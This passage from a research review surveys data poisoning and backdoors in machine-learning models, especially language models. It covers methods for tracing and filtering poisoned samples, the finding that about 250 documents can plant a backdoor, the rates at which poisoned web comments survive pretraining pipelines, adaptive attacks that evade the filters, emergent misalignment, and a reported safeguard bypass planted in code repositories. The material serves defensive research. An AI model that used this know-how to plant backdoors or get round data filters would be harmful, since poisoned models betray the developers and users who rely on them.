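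Shan and colleagues built a method for this situation. It starts from an input $x_a$ that the network misclassified, the wrong label $y_a$, and the stored network and training data. It then removes innocent samples from suspicion until only the poison remains:

1. For every training sample, calculate how the parameters of the network's last layer would change if the network had to give all classes equal probability on that sample. This estimates the effect of forgetting the sample.
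2. Split the samples into two clusters according to these changes.
3. Make a copy of the network forget one cluster, by fine-tuning it to give equal probabilities on that cluster while keeping its answers on the rest of the data.
4. Clear the cluster if the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original network was.
5. Split the remaining suspects again, and stop when no further cluster can be cleared.

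If $\theta^-$ are the parameters after forgetting, the condition in step 4 is

$$\ell(\theta^-;x_a,y_a)\le\ell(\theta;x_a,y_a)$$

The method fine-tunes the network to forget a cluster of training samples, then checks whether the wrong answer becomes less likely. It should if the cluster is poisoned, but not if the cluster is clean, because forgetting clean data leaves the poison as a larger share of what the network has learned. Testing whole clusters suits attacks whose samples work only together, and fine-tuning takes far less time than retraining.

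The table gives averages over 1,000 misclassified inputs for each attack. Precision is the share of flagged samples that were poisoned.

| Attack | Dataset | Precision | Detection rate | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square as trigger | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Yellow square as trigger | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Eyeglasses as trigger | Photographs of faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
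| Bullseye polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Gradient matching | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Clean-label backdoor | Malware files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

High precision matters because a flagged sample may lead to an accusation against whoever supplied it. In the first row, poison made up 10% of the training set, so the method flagged about 25 clean images along with nearly 5,000 poisoned ones. This false alarm rate of about 0.06% is far lower than that of most filters that don't start from a known failure. The same number of false alarms would be a much bigger problem if the attacker had poisoned only 50 images.

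The poisoned samples that the tracing missed seem to have contributed little to the attack. When Shan and colleagues removed only the missed eyeglasses photographs and repeated the attack, its success rate fell by 0.08% on average. Removing the same number of poisoned photographs at random lowered it by 1.02%. They also tested four countermeasures that attackers who knew about the tracing could use, and the most effective reduced precision and the detection rate by less than 4%. Spectral signatures and deep k-NN, adapted for tracing, failed against the stronger attacks.

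The method finds only the poisoned samples that caused the failure under investigation, so samples from another attack can stay in the data. A defender also has to distinguish an attack from an ordinary mistake, since clean models make errors too. Shan and colleagues argue that tracing can deter attackers, because a single successful trace may expose them. But exposing an attacker requires a reliable record of where the data came from, which the method of Baracaldo and colleagues also needs.

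In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send only their updates, so there is no central dataset to search. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for tracing a misclassified input to the participants responsible.

### Tracing the loss of safety in language models

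Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on ordinary instructions (fine-tuning) can weaken these refusals. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) look for the samples responsible. Their setting has no attacker, but the problem resembles clean-label poisoning because the samples look harmless. They cite earlier work in which a model complied with over 70% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 such samples chosen by their gradients, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random samples.

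Their method compares the gradient of each training sample with the gradients of known unsafe responses. It leaves out the matrix $H^{-1}$ from the influence function, because a filter needs only a ranking and not an accurate estimate of the effect. It also uses only the last four blocks of the network. For each layer $\ell$ in those blocks, random projection shrinks the gradient to a 32 × 32 matrix, and the method approximates that matrix by two vectors, $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$, of 32 numbers each. The similarity between training sample $i$ and unsafe response $t$ is

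$$s_{it}=\sum_\ell (u_{\ell,t}^\top u_{\ell,i})(v_{\ell,t}^\top v_{\ell,i})$$

These savings let Reddy and colleagues process all 939,343 samples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in 61 minutes on eight H100 graphics cards. They calculated the gradients with a small 0.6-billion-parameter model, removed the 20% of samples most similar to 43,469 unsafe responses, and fine-tuned larger models on the rest. The table shows how often a model complied with a harmful request after an automated attack appended an optimised string of characters to the request.

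| Model | All data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by a language model judging content | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The gradient filter did best on every model, and performance on other tasks mostly stayed about the same. But the attack still often worked on the three smallest models. The filter lowered the success rate of attacks spread over several turns of conversation by only 3 to 7 percentage points.

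Removing more data didn't always help. On Llama 3.2 1B, attack success fell steadily to 30.3% as the filter removed up to 20% of the samples, but it was 39.0% when the filter removed 40%, slightly higher than with no filter. A defender would have to fine-tune and test several models to find the best amount to remove.

The filter also doesn't reliably distinguish between harmful and useful samples. It removed about 40% of the samples in two collections of safety training data, roughly twice the overall rate. One removed sample was a plain refusal to help share illegal pornography, which ought to make a model safer. Its gradient may have resembled those of unsafe responses because the topics were similar. In other data, the filter tended to remove conversations containing failed Python code and simple arithmetic stories. Reddy and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that such samples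 cause the loss of safety.

They ran a harder test on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. They checked whether gradients could trace the model's harmful answers back to 6,000 samples of insecure code, using 6,000 similar samples of secure code for comparison. In a fine-tuned Mistral model, a random insecure sample scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a fine-tuned Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

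When run on the models before they were trained on the insecure code, the same test gave 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen. The connection became clear only after this training, so a defender who used the earlier gradients to filter the code beforehand would have done little better than guessing. The result also depended on which harmful answers were used, falling to 24.7% when the researchers gave the fine-tuned Qwen model answers written by Mistral. A filter based on that ranking would have removed mostly secure code.

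## Filtering the training data of language models

Fine-tuning sets such as Tulu 3 are tiny compared with the data used for pretraining. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning sets often contain only thousands of examples, each pairing an instruction with a response, so it is practical for a defender to calculate a gradient for every one. Checks on pretraining data have to use much less computation per example.

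Attackers can add poisoned samples to both pretraining and fine-tuning data. Anyone can publish a web page, and some developers build their fine-tuning sets from conversations that users submit.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test an assumption in earlier work on pretraining, that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models seemed safer because poisoning them would take an impractical amount of text. The researchers randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

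The table shows the four model sizes, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing time efficiently. The 250 poisoned documents totaled about 420,000 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

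Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. They compared the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a working backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the poisoned documents being more diluted.

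Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Changing the amount of clean data also made little difference in this experiment.

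Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and measure. The AI developer Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

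### What a 99.9% filter would achieve

A filter with detection rate $d$ lets through a share $1-d$ of the poison. If 250 documents have to survive, the attacker must plant

$$m=\frac{250}{1-d}$$

If an attack needs 250 poisoned samples to get past the filter, an attacker would have to post 2,500 when the filter catches 90% of them, and 250,000 when it catches 99.9%. This would be hard for someone who edits pages by hand, but easier for someone who uses software to post automatically.

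The estimate assumes that each document independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, but documents written to the same pattern tend to pass or fail together. If the filter doesn't detect the pattern, 250 documents may be enough, and if it does, all 250,000 may fail. Planting so many also gives the defender more chances to notice the repetition.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents isn't an exact threshold. Souly and colleagues found that 100 failed and 250 worked, but they tested nothing in between. If an attacker plants only 250, a filter that catches 60% leaves 100, which might be enough to stop the attack. The amount of poison in each document can also vary. Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the data can make that page longer.

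False alarms matter at this scale too. Wrongly flagging 1% of the clean text would cost the largest model 2.6 billion tokens.

### What survives an ordinary pretraining pipeline

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data, but a real attacker's text would first have to get through the developer's crawling and cleaning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of that text would get through if the attacker posted it in the comment sections of ordinary websites.

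They looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. To avoid posting on real websites, they replaced existing comments in the archived pages with their own text, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Each percentage in the table is relative to what passed the previous stage.

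| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes checks that it is in English | 40.4% |
| The page passes a classifier that scores quality | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the dataset would require trying about 187,000 pages. Graf and colleagues estimate between 100,000 and a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail immediately because only about 6,300 of the 187,000 pages would have comments.

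The last three stages remove 94.5% of the pages with injected comments and 92.8% of the pages with ordinary comments, so they remove poisoned pages mainly because they remove most pages of any kind. This still helps the defender if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, but an attacker can compensate by posting more comments.

The pipeline did completely block another route, automatically placed advertisements. Their text never reached the dataset because the plain text that crawlers save does not include it.

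Combining the survival rate with the figure of 250 probably overstates how easy the attack is. The poisoned documents in the first study averaged 1,680 tokens. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text. Documents full of gibberish might also do worse in the quality checks than the fluent questions and answers that Graf and colleagues used. In their tests, automatic rewriting, which some developers now apply to training data, removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims.

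Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on poison that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the lowest poison rate, 0.001% of tokens, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice 63.7% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. That rate amounts to about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments of the length used in the survival test. Fine-tuning on clean data shrank the difference from 11.2 to 2.3 percentage points. At the highest rate, 0.1%, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model after fine-tuning and less than 15% in the largest. This kind of poison may therefore be easier to remove from larger models, though the largest tested here is small by current standards.

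The survival estimate could be too high or too low for a particular developer, because it comes from one open pipeline and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. Websites may also have protections against automated posting that don't show up in an archived page.

### Text anomaly detectors and language-model judges

A filter for fine-tuning data can examine the wording of each example. A text anomaly detector learns the patterns of normal examples and flags the examples that differ most from them. A language-model judge processes each example and classifies it as suitable or unsuitable for training.

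*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested both on 5,040 ordinary maths examples and 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make the trained model reveal other contributors' questions. They contained no harmful text and stayed on the subject of the dataset.

Of the three anomaly detectors, CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text and measures how far each example lies from them. DATE trains a network on tasks built from the text itself, some about single tokens and others about whole sequences. SIK converts each text's representation into a sparse code, in which most entries are zero, and looks for unusual codes. After removing duplicates, Furukawa and Oprea ran each detector on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and the two together. They set each detector to flag 2% of the remaining examples, close to the true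 poison rate.

The judge assessed whether each pair suited the task, answered the instruction, was safe, protected private information and respected the model's safeguards.

| Filter | Instructions: poison caught | Responses: poison caught | Both: poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| DATE | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | – | – | 4.1% |

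Five of the nine detector settings found no poison. DATE found 40% of the poisoned instructions, but only 2% of the instructions it flagged were poisoned. Many of the poisoned instructions were identical, so removing duplicates left only a handful, and the two figures suggest that DATE caught about two out of five. Counting repeated instructions might have been more useful, but it wasn't tested.

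The judge did no better than chance. Its detection rate and precision imply that it flagged about 235 pairs, or 4.6% of the data, and caught 4.1% of the poisoned ones. Its criteria were for identifying unsuitable examples, and each poisoned example was suitable on its own.

CVDD did much better than chance on the responses, flagging roughly 38 poisoned examples and 65 clean ones, probably because the poisoned responses were themselves maths questions, whereas most other responses were solutions. Even so, about 60 poisoned examples would remain. In several of Furukawa and Oprea's experiments, 50 were about as effective as 100, so this filter would probably not have stopped the attack. They didn't test this by retraining a model on the filtered data.

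Filtering may fail even when the judge is told what to look for. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poison can survive data-level defences, and its tests included a judge that was given a full description of the attack.

### GradSentry and the spread of a gradient

A gradient filter examines how an example would change the model rather than the example's wording. The method Reddy and colleagues used to trace a model's loss of safety needs known bad responses for comparison. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that needs neither such examples nor a trusted set.

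They reason that an ordinary example mostly reinforces what the model already does, so its gradient is concentrated in a few directions. A backdoor example also has to link the trigger to the attacker's output, which should spread the gradient over more directions. The filter measures this spread before any fine-tuning:

1. For each example, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output layer, which turns the last inner representation into a score for every possible token.
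2. Keep only the first eighth of the rows and the first eighth of the columns, to save time.
3. Find the 16 largest singular values of this smaller matrix, σ₁ to σ₁₆. Each measures the gradient's strength in one direction.
4. Divide each singular value by their total, so that they add up to 1, and calculate their entropy, which is highest when all of them are equal.
5. Plot the distribution of scores over the whole dataset, and put the cut-off at the lowest point between the peak for low scores and the peak for high ones. If there aren't two clear peaks, use 0.7.
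6. Remove every example above the cut-off.

The score in step 4 is

$$\bar H_i=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16}\sigma_l}$$

Dividing by log 16 keeps the score between 0 and 1. In a smaller version with four singular values, the score is 0.23 when the values are 9, 1, 0 and 0, because one direction dominates, and 0.92 when they are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

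Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on four question-and-answer datasets, using Llama 2 7B and a poison rate of 10%. The triggers were rare character strings, a fixed sentence, words placed in several parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. GradSentry detected every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and attack success fell to zero. The table gives the range over the four attacks. The number of clean examples removed follows from the published detection rates and F1 scores, which combine detection rate and precision.

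| Dataset | Training examples | Attack success, no filter | Clean examples removed, approximate | Clean data kept when there is no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 3,401 | 49.8–99.0% | 246–295 | 89.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 5,000 | 94.0–99.5% | 1–2 | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 5,000 | 95.0–99.0% | 3–4 | 99.9% |
| NQ | 5,000 | 95.9–99.1% | 24–27 | 99.4% |

On WebQA, where the scores of clean and poisoned examples overlap, nearly half of the examples that the filter removed were clean. GraCeFul, an earlier filter that groups gradients into clusters, removed almost no clean examples there. It missed about 11% of the poison, but the attack still failed. GraCeFul did worse when WebQA contained no poison, keeping only 52.5% of the dataset.

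Because GradSentry scores each example separately, it can also work when most of the data is poisoned. It caught all the poison at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, whereas filters that rely on clusters become unreliable when one group is very small or makes up the majority. Scoring an example takes 20 to 50 milliseconds with a 7-billion-parameter model, so scoring the nearly one million samples in Tulu 3 would take one graphics card between 5 and 13 hours, or more if they are longer than the examples timed.

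The score may partly measure the length of the answer, which could explain these results more simply than Zhao and colleagues do. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term per token, and each term can add at most one non-zero singular value. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a two-token answer can't score above 0.25. A score of 0.75, close to the best cut-off on three of the four datasets, requires at least eight tokens. Answers to factual questions are usually short, and all four attacks lengthened them by adding the same invitation to click on a link. Tests on data with long answers would show whether the score also measures something specific to backdoors.

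Zhao and colleagues ran their own adaptive attack, in which they added ordinary sentences and part of the correct answer to the poisoned examples. GradSentry again caught all of them on all four datasets. But the attack kept the same added output, so the result doesn't rule out the explanation based on length. The researchers tested only fine-tuning and left pretraining to future research.

### Agreement between rankings in TraceGuard

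TraceGuard, the filter for image-text pairs that Li and colleagues designed, makes five rankings of the data and counts how many of them place an example in the top 10%. To decide how much to remove, it tries several shares $p$ of the data, starting from the top of one ranking, and picks the one that maximises

$$p\,(c-2)$$

where $c$ is the average count inside the removed part minus the average count outside it. Suppose the top 5% has a contrast of 3.8 and the top 20% has a contrast of 2.2. The results are 0.09 and 0.04, so the filter starts from the smaller cut. It then looks for phrases or sharp drops in the rankings that would separate the suspicious examples more clearly.

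VDC, a filter that uses pretrained models to check whether text and picture agree, did far worse than TraceGuard in the same 19 tests. On average, it caught 46.9% of the poisoned samples and removed 23.0% of the clean data. This check is of limited use when the attacker's text and pictures plausibly match.

TraceGuard has a high average detection rate but fails against some attacks. Against one attack on image-text training, it caught 91.3% of the poison, but the attack's success rate barely changed, from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all the poison lowered the success rate to 1.55%, so the missed samples were enough to sustain the attack. Against another attack, TraceGuard worked at a poison rate of 20% but missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5%.

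Attackers with full knowledge of the filter had mixed results. In one test, they varied both the pictures and the wording, which cut the detection rate to 1% but also reduced the attack's success rate without any filter from 87.4% to 8.1%. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that poison needs some repetition to work. In a different attack, using two alternative wordings reduced the detection rate to 12.7% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.55% to 16.5%, although the attack remained much weaker than it could be.

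TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the data from unpoisoned single-source collections and 20% from a mixed one. It always removes some data because, if no share has enough contrast, it removes the smallest share it tries. The mixed collection probably lost more because each source has its own style and repeated phrases. Li and colleagues warn that the removal of someone's data doesn't prove malicious intent.

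### Provenance and data checks

Anthropic calls in general terms for defences that work at scale even when the number of poisoned samples stays constant. It considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because attackers must choose their samples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into a training set at all, so controlling sources matters as much as inspecting content. The study, which has authors from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls for more research on defences but doesn't recommend a particular filter.

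Graf and colleagues make more specific proposals for pretraining:

- Treat comments separately when converting web pages to text, either removing them or applying stricter filters to them.
- Give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.
- Compare copies of the same page from different crawls, and treat newly added comments as a higher risk.

Websites could help by requiring people to log in, limiting how fast they can post and watching for repetitive comments. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments in the study, so changing its default settings could have a wide effect. These measures don't require anyone to recognise poisoned comments, which is an advantage when the comments read like ordinary text. But they would also reduce legitimate discussion, and they wouldn't stop an attacker who runs a website.

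In the policy report *AI Integrity* (2026), Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining filters for poisoned content with auditable records of which data a developer used and where it came from. They also want private security companies to try to poison frontier models in exercises led by the US government. As a real example of poisoning, they cite a security researcher who in 2025 placed text in public code repositories that later became training data for DeepSeek R1. According to the report, the text let users bypass the model's safeguards.

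Banerjee and Aarne say that protection against tampering still lacks a framework that sets out the threats, defines levels of security and gives concrete guidance. They ask NIST to create voluntary standards covering the whole development of an AI system. A developer who recorded who contributed fine-tuning data could use Baracaldo and colleagues' source test, though one person could still sign up for several accounts.
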